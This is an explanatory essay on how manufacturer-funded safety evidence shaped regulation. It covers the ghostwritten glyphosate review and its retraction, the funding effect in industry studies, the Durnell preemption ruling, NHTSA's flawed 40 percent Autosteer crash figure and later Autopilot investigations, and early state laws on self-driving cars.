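Pesticide makers face stricter requirements than the makers of old industrial chemicals or cleared medical devices because they must submit toxicity studies of the product itself, but they run or pay for most of those studies. Regulators have reviewed glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, several times under this system. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, began selling Roundup in the 1970s, and farmers now use glyphosate more than any other weedkiller.

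In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate's safety by Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that "Roundup herbicide does not pose a health risk to humans". *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans* (Nestle, 2026) lists their more specific claims, including that glyphosate does not damage DNA, cause cancer or affect fertility. Their conclusion about cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for access to the company's files. Readers could therefore tell that Monsanto had helped, but not that its staff might have written the text.

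### The emails and the retraction

In 2017 internal Monsanto emails became public through a lawsuit by people who believed that Roundup had given them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In a 2015 email about planning another paper with outside scientists, Monsanto executive William Heydens suggested saving money by having Monsanto do the writing, while the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

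Bayer says the acknowledgments described Monsanto's role properly, and New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that Williams broke its rule against putting his name to ghostwritten work. The email is still strong evidence that company staff drafted much of the review, since Heydens had no obvious reason to invent this in a private message about costs. It does not show how much of the draft the three named authors changed.

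The journal did not retract the paper for another eight years. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked it to do so. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, investigated and retracted the paper that November. He objected that Monsanto employees appeared to have written parts of it without credit, and that the authors may have taken undisclosed payment from the company. He also criticised them for basing their cancer conclusions on Monsanto's studies alone when they knew that others existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that he had received no earlier complaints, although TerraDaily reports that critics wrote to Elsevier, the journal's publisher, in 2002.

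Sixty-six scientists, many of them toxicologists, want the retraction reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues point out that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro disclosed the gap. This is a fair defence of the omission, but it doesn't answer the charge about authorship. A journal can reasonably withdraw a paper whose real authors it cannot identify, even if the science is sound.

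### Where the citations went

Kaurov and Oreskes (2025) traced the review's influence in *Environmental Science & Policy*. The review was among the most cited 0.1 percent of academic papers on glyphosate, and most papers that cited it did not mention its origins. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations in one database, while Borgert and colleagues count more than 1,200. Kaurov and Oreskes also found the review in dozens of government documents, according to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026).

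Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) describes some of the ways the review was used. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it to answer a question from the public about cancer, and called such reviews the most credible sources available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service continued to cite it without a caveat after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to note that Monsanto had ghostwritten the paper, but more senior editors removed the notes, partly because the journal had not retracted the paper. One user from southern France described a farmers' meeting where a man quoted the article to argue that glyphosate was less dangerous than table salt.

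### Whether regulators relied on the review

Van den Berg wrote that the review had significantly influenced regulators for decades. Citations of the review are weak evidence of this influence, because officials often cite a review for background but judge the product on the original studies. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the main agencies did so here.

In 1985 EPA scientists classed glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen, after a Monsanto study in which some mice developed kidney tumours. They reversed that classification in 1991, after pathologists re-examined the study's slides, and the agency renewed glyphosate's registration in 1993. The 2000 review therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though it may have made it easier to defend.

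The agencies also say they did not need the review. According to Borgert and colleagues, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. Two scientists writing in 2026 said the same about the 2016 assessment by an expert panel of the UN's food and health agencies. Agencies tend to defend their own work, but the claim is plausible because they had full reports of far more studies than the 2000 review covered.

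So the review probably influenced what officials told the public more than what regulators decided. Without it, the main agencies would almost certainly have reached the same conclusions:

| Body | Position on glyphosate and cancer |
| --- | --- |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization | Probably carcinogenic to humans (2015) |
| Joint expert panel of the UN's food and health agencies | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet (2016) |
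| European Chemicals Agency | Evidence does not justify classing it as a carcinogen (2022) |
| EPA | Not likely to cause cancer in humans (2020), but a court threw out that decision in 2022 |

Regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan agree with the EPA. In 2023, the European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years, after the assessment in *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate* (Álvarez, Arena and colleagues, 2023).

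The UN panel and IARC disagree partly because they asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while the UN panel asked whether people would get cancer from the amounts in their food. But the European Chemicals Agency also judges the substance and not the dose, and it still disagrees with IARC. The bigger difference is in the evidence the agencies used.

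### How much of the evidence came from manufacturers

IARC used publicly available studies, while EPA and European regulators also used unpublished company studies. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions on the genotoxicity of glyphosate-based herbicides?* (2019), Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the evidence EPA and IARC used to judge whether glyphosate damages genes. He found that EPA had relied mostly on company studies, 99 percent of which were negative, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70 percent of which were positive. The company studies mostly tested glyphosate alone, but many of the published studies tested the complete weedkiller, including the detergents that help it stick to leaves.

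The reviews that Borgert and colleagues offer as confirmation also involved the industry. One, by Helmut Greim and colleagues (2015), covered 14 long-term studies of rats and mice, nearly all done for manufacturers, and had a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) names it as one of the two. Greim signed the call to reverse the retraction, as did the editor of the journal that published his review. Another paper, published in 2016, summarised the work of four expert panels. The panel on epidemiology, the study of disease in people, also published its own review that year. A 2018 correction disclosed that Heydens had reviewed that review's first draft, according to *INDRA* (2026), which describes a search tool for industry archives.

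*Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* criticises the German agency that prepared the EU's earlier evaluation for adapting its literature review from one by the manufacturers' Glyphosate Task Force. It also argues that officials wrongly dismissed seven of twelve animal studies in which tumours had increased. This second claim is harder to judge, because a rat study may compare 40 kinds of tumour between treated and untreated animals, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about two of them will differ by chance. Officials therefore have to dismiss some increases, and they and their critics disagree about which ones.

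Some large studies of people are independent, including the Agricultural Health Study, in which US government scientists followed about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides. More than four in five had used glyphosate, and in 2018 the researchers reported no link with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A year later Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with five others and found a 41 percent higher risk in the most exposed groups. About 2 in 100 Americans get this cancer during their lives, and a 41 percent increase would raise that to nearly 3. If regulators had used only independent evidence, they would have had fewer studies with more mixed results, and some might have come closer to IARC's view.

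Regulators and courts have continued to re-examine the official judgment on glyphosate. EPA reviewed it several times after 2015, and a court rejected the agency's 2020 decision and said it had not followed its own guidelines on cancer. In 2019, European judges ordered EFSA to release company studies of glyphosate. Since 2021, EFSA has published the studies that companies submit, and companies must notify it when they commission new ones. Outsiders can therefore check evidence that used to be secret, which works against lock-in, although companies still design the studies.

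### The funding effect

Studies tend to favour a product more often when its maker pays for them. Researchers call this the funding effect and have measured it most carefully for medicines. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and devices by who paid for them. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

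The effect varies by subject. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) found a similar gap of 31 percent, but from so few studies that chance could explain it. Much larger gaps have appeared where researchers disputed a product's harms. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reported in 2005 that, of 115 studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, none of the 11 funded by industry reported harm, while 94 of the 104 funded by governments did. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) studied review articles on passive smoking, which are closer to the glyphosate case. They found that 94 percent of authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13 percent of other authors.

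Without committing fraud, a company can make its product look good by choosing what to test it against. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 percent of them. The drugs could not all be better than one another. The researchers pointed to choices such as the dose of the rival drug, each of which can look reasonable on its own.

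The endpoint, meaning the outcome that a study measures, matters as much. Kehoe based his threshold for lead on obvious poisoning, so it missed subtler harm. The choice of animal can also cause a study to miss harm. Bisphenol A acts like the hormone oestrogen, and vom Saal and Hughes noted that some of the industry's studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, three were published as negative, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while FDA had judged only 51 percent of all 74 positive.

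These causes apply unevenly to pesticides. Standard test rules determine much of how studies are designed, and American law requires companies to report evidence of harm to the EPA even if they never publish it. Publication bias is probably a bigger problem in the academic literature that IARC used, because journals prefer positive findings. Independence does not guarantee quality. Mesnage and Antoniou (2017), in *Facts and Fallacies in the Debate on Glyphosate Toxicity*, observe that reviewers with company ties find glyphosate safe below the legal limits while independent academics report harm. But they reject two other academics' claims that glyphosate causes a long list of chronic diseases.

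The funding effect is therefore a reason to trust a company's favourable result less and to ask what the company chose to test, but it can't show that any one result is wrong.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The EPA had never required one. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that clause blocked his claim.

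In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA approved and cannot add a cancer warning without permission, so a jury verdict demanding that warning imposed a requirement different from the federal one. He treated *Riegel*, the 2008 ruling that protects makers of fully approved medical devices, as settling the question. He added that people with new evidence can petition the EPA and go to court if it refuses.

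Durnell's lawyers replied that Missouri law added no new requirement, because federal law already forbids selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning. They also cited a provision that registering a pesticide is not a defence to breaking the federal law, only "prima facie" evidence of compliance, which others can rebut. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch agreed. Jackson argued that if approval does not prove to the EPA that a label is adequate, it should not prove it to a jury. She gave the example of a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon decided that the label should have warned that the product could leak, and fined Monsanto for selling the product.

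Kavanaugh answered that this provision covers only enforcement by the EPA, and that Durnell's reading would leave the clause on uniform labels with almost no effect. He has a practical point, since a company cannot print a different label for every jury. Jackson's example is still a problem for his argument, because it shows the EPA punishing a company for using a label the EPA had approved.

The justices did not decide whether Roundup causes cancer or how good the EPA's evidence was. An approved label blocks a claim whether the agency judged the science well or badly. The court decision that threw out the EPA's 2020 assessment did not change this, because the label stayed in force. Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, had argued that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit*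 (2026). The majority gave both agencies' approvals the same power to block lawsuits.

Bayer faced about 65,000 Roundup cancer lawsuits in February 2026, when it proposed a $7.25 billion settlement. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, writes that the Supreme Court's ruling closes off the main legal argument in those cases. States can still ban a pesticide, however, and the Court did not consider claims that a product's design was defective.

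Lawsuits had already brought about a product change and a disclosure that regulators had not. Bayer announced in 2021 that it would replace glyphosate in American garden products, saying its only purpose was to reduce the risk of lawsuits. A lawsuit also made public the emails about the 2000 review. After *Durnell*, lawyers have less reason to bring such cases and fewer chances to demand a company's files. Federal laws on food, medicines and consumer products have similar clauses, and Hjelmaas expects companies in those industries to use the ruling too.

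## 2017 to 2024: the finding that Tesla's Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

Unlike pesticide makers, carmakers in the United States do not need official approval before they sell a new product. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. Few if any federal rules covered partly automated driving when Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. NHTSA made its first detailed statement about the system's safety after investigating a death.

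### The crash near Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a trailer that a truck was pulling across a highway near Williston. The trailer tore off the car's roof as the car went under it, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. He was using Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that slows the car for traffic ahead.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, also examined the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Brown could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond. Neither he nor the car braked. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The owner's manual restricted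 Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on other roads.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE16-007 on 28 June 2016 and published its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, on 19 January 2017. Its staff had asked a dozen carmakers whether their automatic emergency brakes could respond to crossing traffic, and none had designed them to do so. NHTSA therefore saw no defect in the Tesla's failure to brake for the truck.

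NHTSA also faced the harder question of whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention, and it ordered the company to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought of drivers who lost concentration, fell asleep or became incapacitated, and the company had tested safeguards. In September 2016 it had also added a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored repeated warnings. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's evaluation and the resulting safeguards appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk from misuse. That conclusion rested largely on Tesla's account of its own design process, and it attracted much less attention than the crash-rate finding.

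NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect, though it stated that closing the case did not rule one out. The crash rate takes up one paragraph and one chart in the closing report and does not appear in the conclusions.

### How NHTSA got 40 percent

NHTSA compared how often the cars' airbags went off before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. It published only the rates, without the counts of crashes or miles. When Quality Control Systems Corporation obtained the spreadsheet almost two years later, it found these totals:

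- Before Autosteer: 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million miles.
- After Autosteer: 192 deployments in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million miles.

The crash rate after Autosteer was 39 percent lower than the rate before it. Even with perfect data, this would not have shown that Autosteer prevented crashes. The "after" miles were all the miles driven once a car had the feature, whether or not the driver was using it, as NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote. Tesla had also switched on automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning before it released Autosteer, so all of the "after" miles but only some of the "before" miles were driven with those features. NHTSA's report cites research by an insurance industry institute in which emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 40 percent. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same model and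 year that never had Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only about cars that had it.

The mileage data had a more basic problem. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and the two could be far apart. If a car's last reading before installation was 2,000 miles, its next was 8,000, and its latest was 20,000, NHTSA would have counted 2,000 miles before Autosteer and 12,000 after, ignoring the 6,000 in between. If the first reading was missing, NHTSA counted no miles before Autosteer.

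The records fall into these groups:

| Cars | What Tesla's data recorded | Deployments and miles before | Deployments and miles after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,714 | Exact mileage at installation | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| 8,881 | Readings on both sides, with a gap between them | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| 14,260 | Only the next reading after installation | 15 in none | 46 in 78.4 million |
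| 14,791 | No reading on either side, so NHTSA assumed the car was new when it got Autosteer | 3 in none | 32 in 41.5 million |
| 135 | Other combinations | 0 in 0.1 million | 5 in about none |

In the third and fourth groups, NHTSA counted 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer but no miles. Those cars must have driven some miles that NHTSA left out. Removing the 18 deployments from the total would by itself reduce the drop from 39 percent to 22 percent.

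The rates after installation also vary between groups. The 5,714 cars with exact records had 1.21 deployments per million miles, about twice the rate of the 14,260 cars in the third group. Since all these cars had Autosteer by then, something else must explain the difference, such as who bought the cars, where they drove them, or errors in the records. A comparison that takes its "before" miles mostly from one group and its "after" miles mostly from others will partly measure these differences between the groups.

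### Where the missing miles could go

For the 8,881 cars with a gap, Quality Control Systems Corporation reports that the uncounted miles were 2.6 times the miles NHTSA counted before installation and about 8 percent fewer than the miles it counted afterwards. Either comparison puts the uncounted miles at 58 to 59 million, but nobody knows how many were driven before installation and how many after. The table below shows how NHTSA's result changes with the assumed split, using a total of 58.5 million. The last column covers only the first two groups, leaving out the cars for which NHTSA counted no miles before Autosteer, along with their crashes.

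| Where the 58.5 million miles go | All cars, deployments per million miles | First two groups only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere, as NHTSA had it | 1.33 before, 0.81 after (down 39 percent) | 1.05 before, 0.94 after (down 11 percent) |
| All before | 0.70 before, 0.81 after (up 17 percent) | 0.55 before, 0.94 after (up 70 percent) |
| Half to each | 0.91 before, 0.72 after (down 21 percent) | 0.72 before, 0.75 after (up 4 percent) |
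| All after | 1.33 before, 0.65 after (down 51 percent) | 1.05 before, 0.62 after (down 41 percent) |

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a halving of the crash rate to a large increase. The extremes are unlikely, since the installations probably did not all happen at one end of the gap. Quality Control Systems Corporation found that the gap was concentrated in cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, and took this as a sign that NHTSA had missed many miles driven before installation.

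None of these calculations includes the miles that the 14,260 cars in the third group drove before installation. An average of only about 2,900 miles per car would be enough to eliminate the 39 percent reduction that NHTSA calculated. NHTSA counted "before" miles for only 14,639 of the 28,904 cars that had been driven before installation. It treated the rest as zero, which made Autosteer look better as the amount of missing Tesla data increased.

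### The 5,714 cars with complete records

In the one group of cars with exact mileage at installation, airbag deployments rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles after Autosteer was installed, an increase of 59 percent. Quality Control Systems also ran a regression that adjusted for how far each car had driven, and found that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 3.8.

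This result made headlines as proof that Autosteer was dangerous, but the firm did not go that far. It wrote that it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy, and gave several reasons for doubt:

- In the regression, cars that drove further had fewer crashes, which is the opposite of what anyone would expect. The data may simply be wrong, although a car that spends weeks in a repair shop after a crash will also drive fewer miles.
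- To appear in this group, a car had to survive long enough for Tesla to install Autosteer. Cars that their owners scrapped after earlier crashes are missing, so the "before" rate is probably too low.
- Tesla may not have known about every crash. A violent one on a rural road could have stopped the car from sending its data.

The group also had only 96 deployments and covers 13 percent of the cars. A simple calculation from those counts, ignoring every other problem, gives a plausible increase of anywhere from about 4 percent to 140 percent. The group's results are good evidence that NHTSA should not have published a 40 percent reduction, but weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes.

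Insurance claims provided a separate check on the 40 percent figure. In August 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies claims for American insurers, reported that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the owner's own car. It found no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property, which should also have fallen if Autopilot were preventing many crashes into other vehicles. The result suggests a modest benefit or none, far below 40 percent.

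### 641 days

Quality Control Systems requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, on 24 February 2017, five weeks after NHTSA published the claim. NHTSA promised an answer by mid-April but did not send one. The firm sued in June, and in July the agency refused the request, saying that releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a judge issued an opinion against NHTSA's position, the government released the spreadsheet on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request.

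Throughout that period, critics could not test the figure. In March 2017, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer asked whether emergency braking explained the drop in crashes, but nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could answer him.

NHTSA routinely withheld data until somebody sued, so the secrecy was not a special effort to protect this one finding. Wolfe (2019), in *Dubious Record for Highway Safety Agency in Public Information Lawsuits*, counted 12 lawsuits since 2007 by people seeking the agency's records. Three were still open, and the agency had to produce records in the other nine. Withholding data this way hides mistakes along with sound work. Outsiders still cannot get some records. In April 2026 a federal judge partly sided with Tesla and NHTSA in a suit by the Washington Post, letting them withhold crash narratives and details of the cars' hardware and software because disclosure would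 cause competitive harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

### What Tesla did with the figure

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at 71 mph, killing its driver, Walter Huang. After the crash Tesla said that the US government had found more than a year earlier that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA had written only that the rate dropped after Autosteer was installed, but Tesla credited Autopilot with the drop.

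NHTSA objected within weeks. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2018), it called the analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency explained that it had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, because a higher rate "could have indicated that further investigation was necessary". This was a reasonable screening test, but NHTSA had not described it that way in January 2017, and it waited 15 months to correct the public impression.

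When the reanalysis appeared in February 2019, Tesla replied that the data covered only about 1 percent of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, and repeated that NHTSA had found no defect, according to Claims Journal. The software had changed since 2016, but the objection applies equally to the 40 percent figure, which came from the same miles. By then, Tesla had begun publishing its own crash rates every quarter.

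Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that overworked officials at the agency had done "a back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. That seems the most likely explanation for the original mistake, but it doesn't explain why the agency then spent 21 months resisting the release of the data.

### The safety board disagrees

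The NTSB published its report on the Williston crash in September 2017, eight months after NHTSA had closed its case. It agreed that the truck driver had failed to yield and that Brown had not been paying attention. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which had let him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer warned against. Because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking, the board asked carmakers to find better ways of checking attention. It also asked them to stop their systems from working on roads they were not designed for. It sent these recommendations to six companies, and Tesla was the only one that did not reply.

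The board also asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with these systems switched on. If NHTSA had collected that mileage, nobody would have had to estimate a crash rate from incomplete odometer readings. The board noted that outsiders could not analyse or verify crash data from automated cars without the manufacturer's help.

On 1 March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway, this time at Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. In its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash, the NTSB wrote that this death might not have happened if NHTSA had checked, as the board had recommended, that companies were limiting where drivers could use their systems. It then listed what NHTSA had failed to do in PE16-007:

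- test whether the warnings to hold the wheel actually kept drivers attentive
- find out how many drivers were misusing Autopilot
- work out what would happen if people went on using it on unsuitable roads

All three concern NHTSA's conclusion about misuse, not the crash rate. NHTSA had accepted Tesla's account of how it guarded against misuse, but when the board asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved on Autopilot, the company's lawyers replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". Tesla had detailed logs from its cars that it could have analysed.

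The board asked NHTSA to investigate Autopilot again. NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter of 22 June, writing that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted" at that time. It reasoned that Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is responsible for supervising. It added that many other cars had similar systems and that it was monitoring them all. It also said that a method for checking the limits on where drivers use such systems was complex and potentially impractical. NHTSA did not mention the 40 percent figure or PE16-007 in the letter.

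### The second investigation

Ten months later, in a letter of 19 April 2021, NHTSA (2021) again demanded information from Tesla, citing the 2017 closing report in a footnote and noting that it was not yet opening a formal investigation. It opened one on 13 August. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes at places where emergency crews were working, which injured 17 people and killed one. Krisher's *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (2021) reports that the investigation covered an estimated 765,000 vehicles, nearly everything Tesla had sold in the United States since the 2014 model year. Stephen Ridella, who approved the opening of this investigation, had also approved the closing of the earlier one in 2017.

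In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts them as follows:

| Crashes | What NHTSA found |
| --- | --- |
| 489 | Too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or no connection with the investigation |
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard |
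| 145 | The Tesla left the road when grip was poor, for example in the wet |
| 111 | The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident |

The last three rows add up to 467 crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive, leaving "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

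NHTSA took these results to Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December the company filed a recall of all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer to drivers when the system was on. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened another into whether the remedy worked.

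NHTSA's 2024 results contradict the conclusion that Tesla had dealt adequately with misuse, but they do not strictly refute the 40 percent figure, which had already been discredited for other reasons. NHTSA did not calculate a crash rate per mile, so the 467 crashes do not show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. A system could prevent some crashes and still cause others that a better design would avoid.

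### Whether the figure delayed the recall

Niedermeyer (2019) makes the strongest claim that the 40 percent figure had a lasting effect on regulation. In *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, he writes that it "eliminated any momentum toward regulatory action". Quality Control Systems argues similarly that the long fight over the data helped turn a shaky claim into a settled policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes. Neither cites an official who decided against acting because of the figure.

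The second investigation opened four years and seven months after the first closed, and for about two-fifths of that time no outsider could check the 40 percent figure. The delay is almost four years if measured from the NTSB's Williston report, the first independent evidence that NHTSA could have acted on.

The best argument that the figure mattered is NHTSA's 2018 statement that a higher crash rate could have been a reason to investigate further. If the agency's staff had noticed the missing miles, they could not have reported a drop. They could have used their legal power to demand better data from Tesla, or looked at the cars with complete records, where the rate had gone up. Reporting the drop was an error by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, because a better course was available at the time. That course might have kept the case open for a few more months.

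But NHTSA would probably have closed the case anyway. Its stated reasons were that the brakes and Autopilot had worked as designed and that Tesla had considered misuse, and neither depended on the crash rate. By June 2020, when the agency turned down the NTSB's request, it had publicly disowned the figure for more than two years and called it cursory, so the figure was unlikely to still be holding the agency back.

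NHTSA also kept all its legal powers and continued to use some of them, which suggests it did not consider the question settled. By early 2020 it had started 14 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes involving Autopilot. Documents that Consumer Reports publicised in 2019 showed that NHTSA had subpoenaed Tesla about Autopilot crashes and sent it a cease-and-desist letter over misleading statements about the Model 3's safety ratings (CollisionWeek, 2019).

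Other causes explain the delay better. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, openly preferred voluntary guidance to rules that might "stifle innovation", and the NTSB called NHTSA's approach "misguided" because it waited for problems to occur. NHTSA was also doing less enforcement of every kind. The news organisation FairWarning counted 49 civil penalties in the eight years of the Obama administration and seven in President Trump's four-year term, a fall from about six a year to fewer than two. The second investigation began seven months after the next administration took office. About six weeks before the investigation began, NHTSA had also ordered companies to report crashes involving these systems, which gave its investigators far more cases to work with.

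The NTSB and NHTSA disagreed about safety testing before NHTSA had calculated any crash rate for Tesla. In 2015 the NTSB asked NHTSA to test collision-avoidance systems at higher speeds, and by June 2016 it had rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

Other carmakers were also selling Level 2 systems, and NHTSA had published no favourable crash figure for any of them. If the Tesla figure had been what restrained the agency, NHTSA should have been stricter with those companies. But in 2020 there was still no federal standard for monitoring drivers in any company's cars, and NHTSA's letter to the NTSB said the driver was responsible in all of them. The comparison is limited because NHTSA had more reason to act against Tesla, whose system let drivers go without touching the wheel for longer than some rivals' did and whose crashes got more attention. The figure may have offset some of that extra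 pressure by giving Tesla an official-sounding answer each time somebody died, but nobody has shown that it did more.

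## 2021 to 2026: crash reporting and safety claims for self-driving cars

Before NHTSA closed its first Autopilot case in 2017, several states had passed laws for cars that would need no driver. Engineers call such a system Level 4 if it drives without human supervision under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of one city. Hardly any crash data existed for these cars, so legislators relied on what developers and their supporters expected.

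### What state legislators declared

The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) opens with findings, including that developers had already been testing self-driving cars safely on the state's roads. The statute gives no crash count or mileage to support this. The main developer was Google, whose project later became Waymo. When Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters, Automotive Fleet reported that Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2012) lists five supporters of the bill, including Google and two technology trade groups.

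The bill's sponsor, Senator Alex Padilla, based his argument mostly on human error. In the California Assembly's *Bill Analysis* (2012), he cites 32,885 American road deaths in 2010 and a federal study that found driver error in nearly 80 percent of crashes. The analysis also records a concern that the bill was premature without "extensive on-road experience".

Legislators elsewhere made similar arguments. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* declares that advances in technology have improved the vehicles' safety, "such that these vehicles should be legally permitted". A committee of the Hawaii Legislature (2020) attributed more than 94 percent of road deaths in 2017 to human error and concluded that carmakers needed to develop self-driving technology. But the share of deaths caused by human error is only an upper limit on what a perfect driver could prevent, and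 it can't be used to predict how many mistakes a machine will make.

These declarations did not determine how strict each state became. Hawaii's *Act 21* (2020) allowed only testing, with a human driver always in the car. Florida's 2012 law, *CS/HB 1207*, states an intent to encourage "safe development, testing, and operation", rather than a finding that the cars are safe. Yet Florida was the first state to let fully autonomous cars run without a backup driver, under a 2016 law that its sponsor wrote while working with Audi and Google, according to Florida Trend. California had declared the cars safe in 2012, but NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a review of state laws as of 2018, calls the state's rules the strictest in the country.

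### The analysis filed in Montana

Montana's transportation committee studied self-driving cars in 2023 and 2024. According to the *2023-2024 Interim Summary Report* (Callon, 2024), it heard from the industry's trade association, the truck developers Kodiak and Aurora, and Hyundai. Its staff also reviewed federal crash reports and found no crashes in Montana, where no such cars were operating. They noted that most crashes elsewhere had happened in cities, in daylight and on dry roads. Companies probably drove the cars mainly in those conditions.

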